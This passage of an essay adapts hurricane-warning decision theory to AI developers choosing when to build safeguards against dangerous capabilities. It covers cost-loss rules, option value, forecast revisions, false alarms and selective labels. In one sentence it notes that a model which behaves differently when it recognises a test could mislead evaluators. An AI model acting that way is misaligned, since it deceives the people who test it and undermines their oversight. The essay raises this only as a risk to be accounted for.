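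Regnier and Harr, in *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, accept that backward induction is unrealistic in most emergencies, because officials can't quantify how the forecasts will evolve or what delay will cost. They propose a simpler tool called an "information forecast", which is an estimate of how much better the forecast will be in six or twelve hours. In their example, a powerful hurricane is 36 hours away and the chance of hurricane-force winds is 30%. In Miami, forecasts won't improve much for at least 12 hours, so it could be right to evacuate immediately. In Norfolk, they will improve dramatically within 12 hours, so the official could wait. If the storm curves out to sea, nobody needs to leave, and if it doesn't, the official can still order a faster evacuation.

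An AI developer may find it easier than a city does to predict when its uncertainty will fall, because much of what it learns about a model comes from tests that it schedules itself. If the main biology tests finish in three weeks, the developer should probably wait for the results before making any decision that can be delayed that long.

### Preparing faster

An official who needs 72 hours to evacuate a city has to decide using a forecast made three days ahead. If the evacuation took 48 hours, the official could use the better forecast that comes out a day later.

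Slow preparation leads to many false alarms. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) considers officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes. With typical evacuation times, at least 76% of their evacuations will be for storms that miss, and in some places over 90%.

Regnier and Harr estimated how quickly false alarms fall as preparation gets faster. They set each city's rule for starting preparations so that it would catch 90% of the storms that hit, then counted the storms that would trigger preparations but miss. With 24 hours' notice, these false alarms made up 36% of all threatening storms for Norfolk and 48% for Miami. New Orleans stood to gain most from cutting its preparation time from 24 hours to 18. Cuts made little difference if a city still needed more than about 40 hours to prepare.

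*What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020), a later study of the National Hurricane Center's forecasts for 2014 to 2018, was more encouraging about long preparation times. It found that for some regions that need 48 to 72 hours to prepare, each six hours cut from that time can lower the false-alarm rate by more than 10%. The older study may have found so little to gain beyond 40 hours because its model had very little skill.

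Better forecasts can provide the same extra time, but they improve slowly. Predictions of hurricane tracks 72 hours ahead are now more accurate than 24-hour predictions were 40 years ago, according to *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a research summary from the American Economic Association. That is a gain of about two days in four decades. A city that found a way to evacuate a day faster would get a comparable benefit from the forecasts it already has.

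A developer can gain in the same way by shortening the time it needs to put safeguards in place. In the running example, the value of System A's message in June depends on what the developer can still do by then:

| Safeguards available in June | Expected expense |
|---|---|
| None, because there isn't time to build them | 10 (protect in March) |
| At a cost of 30 | 10 (protect in March, since waiting would cost 11.2) |
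| At a cost of 15 | 7.6 |
| At a cost of 10 | 6.4 |

System A is equally accurate in every row, but it is worth nothing in the top two because the developer has already taken protective action by the time the message arrives.

Suppose the June cost is 30, and the developer could halve it by spending 1 in March on groundwork, such as writing the conversation filters and testing them on an older model. It would then spend a total of 1 + 7.6 = 8.6, a saving of 1.4 per model. If it left the June cost at 30 and instead improved the forecast, raising System A's hit rate from 0.8 to 0.9, the cost of waiting would fall to 9.8, a saving of only 0.2. A developer in this position should do the groundwork before it pays for a better forecast.

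Faster preparation also helps when forecasters disagree about the pace of AI progress. In the earlier illustration, where a dangerous ability arrived once METR's time horizon had grown tenfold, a developer that took a year to build safeguards finished 71 days too late at the fastest growth rate. A developer that took nine months would finish about 20 days early even at that rate, so it wouldn't need to know which growth rate was right.

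### Choices that can't be undone

The examples so far make waiting look attractive because money spent on safeguards can't be recovered if they prove unnecessary. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of wild land. A landowner who leaves a valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but one who builds can't restore it after learning that people would have valued it more undeveloped. The expected benefits of building should therefore exceed those of preservation by at least the value of the lost option. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. In their 1994 textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies, which give up the chance to wait for news about demand when they build a factory.

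An early abstract by Regnier and Harr, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, puts this into the cost-loss rule. Instead of preparing whenever C is less than pL, the decision-maker prepares only if

C < pL − value of waiting

In the running example, pL is 20. A developer that can wait for System A faces an expected cost of 7.6, so being able to decide later is worth 12.4. Under the rule, the developer should wait, because C is 10, which is more than 20 − 12.4 = 7.6.

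Whether option value favours caution depends on which action is harder to reverse. A developer that holds back a model's weights for another month can still publish them afterwards, but once it publishes them, anyone can copy them and the developer can't get them back. Waiting therefore has option value, which can justify holding the model back even when the probability is below the ordinary action probability.

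Suppose the chance of a crossing is 0.05. The ordinary rule would permit release without safeguards, because the expected loss is 5 and safeguards cost 10. Suppose also that System A's report is due in a month, when safeguards will cost 15. The developer could publish the weights today, keep the model back until the report, or offer it through its own servers. Using its own servers would let the developer add safeguards later, but a quarter of any loss would have happened by then.

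| Choice today | Expected expense |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 5.0 |
| Offer the model on the developer's servers and decide again in a month | 4.0 |
| Hold the model for a month, then decide | 3.0, plus the cost of the delay |

Based on the table, the developer should hold the model if the loss from a month's delay is less than 1, and offer it on its own servers if the loss is greater. Publishing the weights today is the best choice only if its other benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model, exceed those of server access by at least 1.

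Delaying a release can also do irreversible harm. If a model would have helped researchers find a treatment six months sooner, some patients who could have been treated will die during those six months. The fact that a release can't be undone is a reason to wait, but it has to be weighed against what people lose in the meantime. For a very useful model, the loss from each month of delay could easily be larger than the option value of waiting.

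Not every delay creates option value, either. If no new test or forecast is due during the month, or if the developer will release the model regardless of the forecast, it still faces an expected loss of 5, plus any loss from the delay itself.

### Which lead times matter most

Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, ask whether forecasts of the next few months or of the next decade are more useful to someone who can keep adjusting their plans. In their mathematical model, a decision-maker chooses a level of some activity in each period, such as how much protection to have. The best level changes over time, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it. Changing the level adds a further loss that grows with the square of the change, so one change of four units adds four times as much loss as four changes of one unit.

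Early warning lets people adjust gradually, which would seem to favour long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen first looked at each lead time separately, ignoring how forecasts at different ranges affect each other's usefulness. If uncertainty grew quickly enough with lead time, a small gain in accuracy was worth more in long-range forecasts than in short-range ones.

The result changed when they allowed for the shorter-range forecasts that would arrive later. They imagined the decision-maker dividing a limited amount of accuracy among forecasts with different lead times. In their main case, most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little to anything beyond ten. This held even when changes were so expensive that the decision-maker responded to less than a tenth of the variation in the best level. Errors in a long-range forecast did little damage because the decision-maker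 could use an accurate short-range forecast to correct them in time.

An earlier version of the paper, *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017), applied the model to 45 years of Atlantic hurricane forecasts. Forecast errors had fallen most at long range, but for many decision-makers, most of the added value came from the smaller improvements at short and medium range.

If a developer got a new capability forecast every quarter, one to four periods would cover the coming year, so it would do better to ask forecasters about its next release or two than about 2030. But several features of the model fit AI badly. It treats too much protection as just as bad as too little, whereas in the running example a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a needless safeguard. And as Millner and Heyen point out, the model suits people who can't influence what they are forecasting. They contrast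 a town adapting to climate change with the whole world trying to limit it. A developer is only partly in the town's position, because it chooses how to train its next AI model.

The model also lets the decision-maker change course at any time, with a penalty for switching. The AEA summary contrasts this with farmers, who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't switch if the weather forecast turns out wrong. Publishing weights is like the farmer's choice, and so is starting work on a safeguard that takes a year to build. The developer needs a forecast for that safeguard at least a year before release, because even an accurate forecast three months before release comes too late unless the developer can find a way to build the safeguard in that time.

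## How successive forecasts should change

Good forecasters don't expect their next revision to raise or lower their forecast on average. If a team puts the chance of a crossing at 0.2 today but expects to put it at 0.3, on average, a month from now, it already has a reason to say 0.3. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that might replace it. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

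With System A, the average probability of a crossing after its message equals the probability before it. Before the message arrives, the probability is the base rate of 0.2. There is a 24% chance of a warning, which raises the probability to 0.667, and a 76% chance of no warning, which lowers it to 0.053. The weighted average is 0.24 × 0.667 + 0.76 × 0.053 = 0.2.

The forecast is about three times as likely to fall as to rise, but a rise would be about three times as large, so the expected change is about zero. A developer that says in March that the forecast will probably fall by June may well be right, but that doesn't justify using a figure below 0.2 in March.

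### The size of a revision

Nobody can predict which way a forecast will move on average, but the likely size of the revision depends on how much more accurate the later forecast will be. Jewson and colleagues derive this relationship for normally distributed forecasts, which consist of a best estimate and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the error). The forecasts might be of a new model's score on a biology test. Let a be the actual score, m2 the March forecast and m1 the June forecast.

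- March error: e2 = m2 − a
- June error: e1 = m1 − a
- Revision: δ = m1 − m2 = e1 − e2

Rearranging the last line gives e2 = e1 − δ. If e1 and δ are independent, their variances add up to the variance of e2. Jewson and colleagues argue that in a well-made forecast they must be independent. If large upward revisions tended to leave the June forecast too high, for example, the forecasters would notice the pattern and lower the June forecast to allow for it. Writing s2 and s1 for the standard deviations of the two errors, we get

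variance of the revision = s2² − s1²

If a forecast has a standard error of 10 points in March and 6 points in June, the revision between the two months should have a standard deviation of √(100 − 36) = 8 points.

That number helps decide whether to act now or wait. If the capability threshold is a score of 70 and the March forecast is 58, with a standard error of 10, the chance of a crossing is 11.5%. Safeguards cost 10 in March or 15 in June, and an unprotected crossing costs 100, as before.

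| Standard error in June | Standard deviation of the revision | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 8 points | 5.6 | Wait |
| 9.5 points | 3.1 points | 10.2 | Protect now, for 10 |

The March forecast is the same in both rows. The developer should wait only when it expects a large revision, because a small revision would give it little new information.

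To use the formula in March, the developer has to estimate what its error will be in June. That estimate usually comes from past errors, and AI forecasters have few of those. Even with little data, though, the developer can use the formula to check whether its expectations are consistent. A team that expects to halve its standard error by June can't also expect its forecast to stay the same, because halving the error implies a revision whose standard deviation is 87% of the March standard error.

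### Movement and uncertainty

Variances add in the same way for probabilities. A forecast that starts at p ends at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't, and the variance of that final value is p(1 − p). Nobody can predict one revision of a good forecast from the earlier ones, so the revisions are uncorrelated and the averages of their squares add up to p(1 − p), however many revisions there are.

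Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They call p(1 − p) the uncertainty of a forecast p, and they measure movement by summing the squared revisions. From the first forecast to the known outcome, the average movement should equal the initial uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.2, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For System A, the message contributes 0.069 of this on average, and learning the outcome contributes the other 0.091, which is also A's Brier score.

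Suppose a team's forecasts run 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and finally 0, once it is clear that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. The squared revisions are 0.09, 0.09, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, which sum to 0.52, more than three times the expected 0.16. The team seems to be overreacting to each piece of news.

But 0.16 is only an average. A perfect forecaster who learned nothing until the final test would stay at 0.2 and then jump to 0 or 1. One time in five the jump would be to 1, a movement of 0.64, which is more than the erratic team's total. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 0.2 can have a movement of at least 0.52 up to about 31% of the time (0.16/0.52). To reject a single sequence as irrational at the usual 5% level, their tighter formula requires a movement of about 2.2. They say these limits are conservative and the true cutoffs are probably much lower.

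A single sequence of forecasts with very little movement proves even less. Imagine an ability that has a 20% chance of appearing within a year, with the same risk in each quarter. As long as it doesn't appear, the forecast should fall from 0.2 to 0.15, 0.11, 0.05 and 0, for a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of only 0.01. A perfect forecaster would produce this sequence four times out of five, even though the steady downward revisions look like a mistake the forecaster should have foreseen. In the other fifth of cases, the ability appears and the forecast jumps to 1, which brings the average movement up to 0.16.

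Testers therefore need to combine many sequences. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that their main test becomes reliable when the total movement reaches about 3. For forecasts that start at 0.2, that takes about 19 questions. A developer with a few major models a year won't have that many questions about threshold crossings alone, but it could test its forecasters on a larger set that includes benchmarks and releases.

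The rule can be applied before the answers are known because it also holds for part of a sequence. Over any part, average movement should equal the average fall in uncertainty. By the time the erratic team's forecast reaches 0.3, its forecasts have moved by 0.43, while its uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.21. This is useful for AI because the truth about a model's ability may never be fully known.

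Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so a developer might be able to identify forecasters who habitually overreact. Random reporting errors could also produce excess movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to account for the 20%. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a betting exchange, came close to passing the test once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

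A forecast can move too much because the forecaster overreacts to news or forgets the base rate, or too little because they underreact or cling to an earlier view. The same person may make both kinds of error. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who tracks AI regularly sees weak evidence, such as new benchmark scores, and only occasionally a result as informative as a controlled laboratory trial. Such a forecaster's errors in the two directions could cancel out, allowing them to pass the test on average.

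The test also can't detect a mistaken revision that starts from exactly 0.5. If a person's forecasts are consistent with one another but rest on a wrong picture of the world, the test can't detect the error unless the data include the true outcomes.

### When two forecasts share their errors

When a second forecast agrees with the first, there is little or nothing to revise. Their agreement is reassuring only if one could have been wrong without the other.

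Give the developer two forecasts of System A's quality, both before it has to act, with safeguards at 10. It protects if either one warns. If their errors are independent, both miss the same crossing only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the combined hit rate is 0.96. The combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The average expense is

10 × (0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.19) + 100 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 4.24

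That is well below the 6.4 for one system, and V rises from 0.45 to 0.72. If the two systems share every error, the second adds nothing and the expense stays at 6.4.

Two warning systems might miss the same crossings but raise false alarms for unrelated reasons. Acting whenever either one gives a warning then adds the second system's false alarms without catching any more crossings.

| Errors | Protect if either warns | Protect only if both warn |
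|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4.24 | 8.56 |
| Same misses, independent false alarms | 7.12 | 5.68 |
| All the same | 6.40 | 6.40 |

So the developer needs to know whether its forecasts make independent errors or share the same misses before it can choose a rule for combining them. With these numbers, acting on any warning is the best rule when errors are independent but the worst when misses are shared, even though it sounds cautious.

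There is a serious possibility that AI evaluations and forecasts will share the same errors. Two teams may both underestimate a model's ability because they test it with the same weak prompts, or without the software tools that a determined user would add. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could also mislead both teams. Any faults in METR's tasks will affect every forecast that extends METR's trend. The four low forecasts in the 2022 tournament may also have been low for the same reason.

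A developer that treats two forecasts as independent when they share errors will be overconfident. After two independent systems give "no warning", the probability of a crossing is 1.2%. If the systems share all their errors, it is still 5.3%. Our developer would skip safeguards in both cases, but one with an action probability of 3% would wrongly release the model without them if it assumed independence. A second forecast adds more information when it rests on a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices instead of another written exam.

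### Jumpy forecasts

Weather forecasters call erratic changes between successive forecasts "jumpiness". *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, 2024) distinguishes a forecast that narrows the previous one from a forecast that contradicts it. If Monday's forecast has a hurricane landing somewhere in Texas or Louisiana, and Tuesday's has it landing near the border between the two, the forecast has improved. If Tuesday's forecast instead has the storm heading for Florida, which Monday's did not include, Monday's range of possibilities was too narrow.

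According to ECMWF, the European weather centre, ten and a half days before 8 December its temperature forecast for that day fell to about −2°C, give or take 3 or 4 degrees. Three days later the forecast rose to about 6°C, with a margin of 8 to 10 degrees, and three days after that it settled at about 4°C, plus or minus 2 or 3. The second forecast was closer to the last one than the first was, but it was also less certain. The first forecast's margin was probably too small, because its range reached only about 2°C, below the final forecast of about 4°C.

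Comparing forecasters can help to show why a forecast keeps jumping. Before Hurricane Laura in 2020, ECMWF's predicted tracks jumped so much that they made it harder for the US National Hurricane Center to work out which parts of the Gulf coast were at risk. Other centres' forecasts of the storm didn't jump like this, which suggests that the problem was in ECMWF's system rather than the storm.

Forecasters lose their users' trust when their forecasts jump around. Richardson cites several works on this, including a 2011 paper by McLay. Richardson also cites a survey in which warning coordinators in the US National Weather Service named inconsistency as a key problem that damaged credibility. Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues (2011), in *On forecast (in)consistency in a hydro-meteorological chain*, ask whether inconsistency in flood forecasts is a "curse or blessing". It can be either, since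 a forecast that never changed would not reflect any new information.

Some forecasters change their forecasts less than new evidence calls for, in case they have to reverse the change later. This makes the sequence look steadier, but it can destroy the forecast's value. Suppose System A's team moves its forecast only halfway to the probability the evidence supports. When there is no warning, it reports 0.126 instead of 0.053, which is above the developer's action probability of 0.1. The developer therefore protects every model, and its expense rises from 6.4 back to 10.

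Publishing less often is a better remedy. *Optimal Updating of Forecasts for the Timing of Future Events* (Shumsky, 1998) studied the take-off forecasts that American air traffic managers used to prevent congestion. If a plane was still on the ground at its forecast take-off time, the system kept adding about five minutes. In the paper's example, a forecast of 28 minutes changes to 35, 40, 45 and 50 before the plane leaves at minute 47. Each revision was predictable. A plane that hasn't left after 30 minutes may well have a real problem, and a forecast based on how long such delays usually last would have gone straight to 39 minutes and then to 48.

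Shumsky's method penalizes each update as well as each error, because updates take work and because managers come to distrust a system that keeps changing its forecasts. In his numerical examples, when a flight's take-off time was very uncertain, the method produced fewer updates and more accurate forecasts.

How much harm erratic forecasts do also depends on the action probability. The sequence that jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 and back doesn't drop below 0.1 until the end, so our developer could have ignored the swings. A developer with an action probability of 0.4 would have changed its decision four times.

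### Reading revisions of AI timelines

Most published AI timelines give a median date, which can drift even if the forecaster is perfect. Suppose an ability has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it hasn't arrived, a 20% chance in each later year. The median arrival year is 2030. If 2027 passes without the ability, the median moves to 2031, and it moves another year later after each further year without it. The average arrival date follows the martingale rule, so its expected change is zero. It starts at 2031, with an 80% chance of moving one year later and a 20% chance of moving four years earlier. The median has the same 80% chance of moving one year later but can move only three years earlier, so on average it moves 0.2 years later. Repeated delays in a timeline are therefore not enough to show that it was a bad forecast.

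Dates also lack the natural scale that probabilities have. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be ordinary for a rational forecaster if some extreme outcomes are possible. To judge the revisions, one needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. If the expected date has a standard deviation of four years, its squared revisions should add up to 16 on average by the time the event happens. Three revisions of two years each would add up to 12, so they wouldn't be suspicious. Timelines rarely include enough detail for this calculation.

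Before comparing two dates, a reader should also check why the forecast changed. New evidence is only one reason. Forecasters may also have changed their method, or the definition of the event. In this invented case, all three happen at once:

| Stage | Probability of a crossing |
|---|---|
| June forecast | 0.20 |
| September, after new test results | 0.15 |
| With a new forecasting method as well | 0.25 |
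| With a broader definition of the threshold as well | 0.35 |

The tests were reassuring, but anyone who saw only the published figures, 0.20 and 0.35, would conclude that they had gone badly. The change of method still belongs in the record of revisions, because it concerns the same event and a forecaster whose new methods always move the forecast in the same direction has a predictable bias. The broader definition describes a different event, so it should start a new sequence of forecasts.

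The AI Digest survey gives a fairly clear example of new evidence changing forecasts. On the same FrontierMath question, the median forecast was roughly 28% among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and roughly 45% among those who answered afterwards. The two groups were different people, so this isn't strictly a revision, but the announcement is the obvious explanation for most of the gap.

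Other timelines are harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes median dates for AI milestones, and Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, has a date for "weakly general AI". Over part of 2025 and 2026 the two moved in opposite directions. AI Futures was forecasting when AI could take over a company's coding, while the Metaculus forecast is for when a single system will pass a fixed list of tests, including a Turing test and an old video game. Because these are different events, the opposite movements don't necessarily mean that either group misread the evidence. Rapid progress in coding could move the first date earlier while the second moved later because nobody had tried the whole list. AI Futures also replaced its "superhuman coder" milestone with an "automated coder" and built a new model, so even its own dates don't form one sequence.

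In early 2026, Cotra changed her mind about a single question, how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year. But the new measurement for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that it was weak evidence, which people tend to overreact to. That doesn't show that she overreacted, and the later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are too wide to show whether she did.

METR's own estimate of the doubling time fell from about seven months to 89 days, then rose to four months. The drop was partly because the first figure described growth since 2019 and the second only growth since 2024. By the time Newsroom America reported the four-month figure, METR had also changed the set of tasks. In the earlier illustration, where safeguards take a year to build, a developer following these estimates would have expected to be ready in time, then too late, then in time again.

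## How earlier errors affect later decisions

A developer that delayed its last model unnecessarily, or released one that proved dangerous, will approach the next forecast differently, although the cost-loss calculation treats each release separately. The error may have changed how much its managers trust the forecasters, the cost of protection, or the decision rule itself. The developer also has to work out whether the forecast was wrong at all, which can be difficult.

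### Ignored warnings

System A saves the developer 3.6 per model only if managers act on every warning. Suppose they heed a share q of the warnings and ignore the rest, and that the warnings they ignore are as accurate as those they heed. With q at 1 the average expense is 6.4, and with q at 0 it is 20, the same as never protecting. In between it is

20 − 13.6q

This figure falls to 10 when managers heed about 74% of the warnings (q ≈ 0.74). If they heed fewer, the developer would do better to ignore forecasts and always protect. If they heed half, the figure rises to 13.2.

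Managers could easily lose patience with System A, because a third of its warnings are false. Its false-alarm rate is only 0.1, but harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by four to one. Studies of public warnings usually report the share of warnings that prove false, known as the false-alarm ratio. This ratio can be very high for someone with a low action probability.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses Aesop's fable to show how false alarms affect later decisions. Six villagers who leave their work for an hour lose about $60 between them, and a wolf might kill three sheep worth $600 in all. The villagers' cost-loss ratio is therefore 0.1, and the boy should raise the alarm even when he thinks there is only a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to nine in ten of his alarms would then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped believing him after two or three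 false alarms.

Roulston and Smith then assume that people obey fewer warnings when forecasters issue them at lower probabilities. In the simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, so 60% obey a forecaster who warns at 60% and 10% obey one who warns at 10%. If all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold for a user with a C/L of 0.1 is about 59% under their formula. Warning at that level instead of 10% cuts the expected cost by 28%. The 60% threshold that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather would look far too high under the ordinary rule.

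The saving is often much smaller. Raising the threshold cuts costs by less than 5% when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are so intolerant of false alarms that they respond only to near-certain warnings. Roulston and Smith also had no data on how compliance changes with the threshold, a relationship they call poorly understood.

Misses can damage trust too. In a model of flood warnings, *Socio-meteorology* (2021) finds that the best warning threshold depends on whether false alarms or misses damage trust in the forecaster more, and should be relatively high if false alarms do. The choice of threshold matters more as forecasts become more accurate.

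### Evidence on the "cry wolf" effect

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), 240 students played a cost-loss game for 100 rounds. In each round, a student could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Half the students faced a cost of 25 tokens and the others 75, and the chance of a loss averaged 50%. Depending on their group, students saw the probability of a loss for each round, advice on what to do, both, or neither.

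Without a forecast, the best choice was to pay if the cost was 25 and to gamble if it was 75. Past forecast errors made students less likely to follow a forecast, but only when following it meant departing from this default. Bolton and Katok's explanation is that people who lose faith in a forecast go back to what they would have done without it.

If that is right, the damage from lost trust depends on the developer's default. The developer in the running example protects by default, so if it stopped trusting System A, it would go back to protecting every model, at an extra cost of 3.6 per model. A developer that counts only 20 of the 100 in losses would instead never protect. This would raise its own cost by only 0.8 per model, from 3.2 to 4.0, but society's cost by 13.6.

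The format of the forecast strongly affected students' decisions. When the best action was to depart from the default, students who saw only advice took that action 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 88% to 94% for those who saw only the probability and 82% to 91% for those who saw both. Advice alone did work slightly better when it agreed with the default. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained to some students how they had calculated the advice, but found little evidence that the explanation could replace the probability.

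*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how false alarms affect people deciding whether to salt icy roads. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to the decisions or to whether people followed the advice. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both. A developer's forecasters should therefore probably give managers a probability with each recommendation before considering a higher threshold for warnings.

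Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios and found more deaths and injuries where the ratio was higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, found that neither the number of warnings in a county nor its actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the residents surveyed thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

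Both studies have weaknesses. People may misreport their own behaviour in surveys, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties, such as housing quality. The studies are also weak evidence about AI companies, because managers would remember every warning that had delayed a product, whereas residents evidently don't know their county's false-alarm ratio. The students in the laboratory, who saw the result of every round, may be a closer comparison.

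One remedy is to explain the false alarm afterwards. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) says that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) says much the same about people who understand the basis for a warning.

Forecasters can also say in advance how many false alarms to expect. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, villagers call the boy an alarmist when no wolf appears, although he had told them a wolf was unlikely. If System A's team tells managers that one warning in three will be false, two false alarms in the first six warnings shouldn't reduce the managers' trust.

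### Runs of errors

Several errors in a row may do more damage than the same number spread out. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* therefore applies penalties for compounding losses and lost trust when misses or false alarms come one after another. According to the World Bank's *Reproducibility Guide* (2026), the study used this method on a year of five-day temperature and wind forecasts for cities in southern Europe and South Asia.

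In some southern European cities, the European weather centre's physics-based model caught more of the extreme events, so it was better for users with cheap protection. Its machine-learning model raised fewer false alarms and was better when protection was expensive. The developer faces the same choice between Systems A and B. The study's assumed penalties for lost trust often substantially changed the conclusions that forecast skill alone would have suggested. But the study tested several sizes and shapes of penalty instead of measuring how quickly people lose trust, so it can't show which conclusion is right for a given city.

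Compounding hurts the developer more when misses cluster. Suppose a miss straight after another miss does twice the usual damage, perhaps because the first has used up the goodwill and staff needed to deal with the second. If System A's misses are independent, the extra damage adds only 0.16 to the average expense of 6.4. If half of its misses come straight after another one, which could happen if a single blind spot caused them, the extra damage adds 2.

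### Overreacting to an error

After a miss, the developer may decide to protect every model from then on. After a false alarm, it may decide that the warnings are worthless and stop protecting. If System A is still as accurate as before, both reactions are mistakes, but one leads to larger losses than the other.

| Reaction | Expense per model | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep following System A | 6.4 | 0 |
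| Always protect, after a miss | 10 | 3.6 |
| Never protect, after a false alarm | 20 | 13.6 |

Overreacting to a false alarm is nearly four times as costly as overreacting to a miss, and the developer will have more occasions to do it, because System A produces eight false alarms and four misses in every 100 models. Everyone in the company will also notice a false alarm that cost months of sales, but a miss may go unnoticed for a long time if nobody has misused the model yet.

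People may not be good at weighing false alarms and misses separately. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much people would pay for warnings of different quality. The amounts didn't fully reflect how the costs of each kind of error changed with the likelihood of the event. The results best fit a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses alike. If System A had missed one crossing and raised one false alarm, a manager using that rule would count both errors equally against it, although the miss was far more serious.

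### Outcomes that stay hidden

A developer can learn only from errors it finds out about. If it adds safeguards after a warning and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been harmless without them.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome (the "label") that would show whether it was right. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017. Medical researchers have long called a closely related problem verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, such as those they already suspect are ill, their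 estimate of how well a cheaper test works can be badly wrong.

Suppose the developer follows System A for 100 models and learns the truth only about those it didn't protect.

| | Crossed | Didn't cross | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | – | – | 24 |
| **No warning** | 4 | 72 | 0 |

The developer's records don't show how many of System A's 24 warnings were right. If all of them were, its hit rate is 0.86 and its false-alarm rate is zero. If none were, its hit rate is zero and its false-alarm rate is 0.25.

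In the records, the chance of a crossing after "no warning" is 0.053, which is low enough to skip safeguards. That is the figure that matters most to this developer. But the developer can't tell whether the warnings are reliable, so it doesn't know whether it is wasting 10 on each of those 24 models.

Even the figure of 0.053 would take many years to establish. In 20 releases without a warning, System A would produce about one miss on average, and the chance of exactly one is 38%. If the true probability of a miss after "no warning" were 0.101, as with System B, the chance of exactly one would still be 27%. The developer should skip safeguards in the first case and keep them in the second, but seeing one miss in 20 releases would hardly help it tell which case it was in. It would need about 26 releases to get 20 without a warning, which would take more than six years at four releases a year.

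A forecast may also miss a crossing without any visible harm. If only one crossing in ten leads to a disaster, the developer has roughly a 10% chance of seeing a disaster in those 20 releases. Releasing 20 models without safeguards and seeing no disaster is therefore very weak evidence that the forecasts are good.

Statistical corrections can't easily fill in the missing outcomes. A common approach gives extra weight to cases with known outcomes that resemble the missing ones. If the developer protects every model that triggers a warning, it has no unprotected models with warnings to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. It proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree, although that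 could mislead a developer whose experts all make the same mistake.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses decision-makers, such as judges, who may know things that aren't in the data. Similarly, staff at an AI company who have used a model for weeks might override a "no warning" from System A for good reasons that nobody wrote down. The models that the company did release without safeguards would then be safer than you would expect from System A's message alone, and System A would look better than it is.

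A bank can solve the problem by lending to a few doubtful applicants and seeing who repays. No developer should try the equivalent, releasing some models without safeguards after a warning, because each release would add 56.7 to the expected loss, and most of that would fall on other people.

Unlike a bank, an AI developer can test a model for a dangerous ability without releasing it. It could run its full set of tests on every model, including those it has already decided to protect, in a secure setting with the safeguards switched off. That would fill in most of the 24 unknowns. The developer needs these results to judge the next warning, though it may be tempted to skip the tests because they won't change the current release.

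Developers could also pool their results. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies decisions made by several people, perhaps by different standards. A lenient bank's records show what happens when applicants like those a strict bank rejects get loans. Similarly, a cautious developer could learn from a rival that released a similar model with fewer safeguards, provided the rival looked for misuse and shared what it found.

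### Forecasts that change the event

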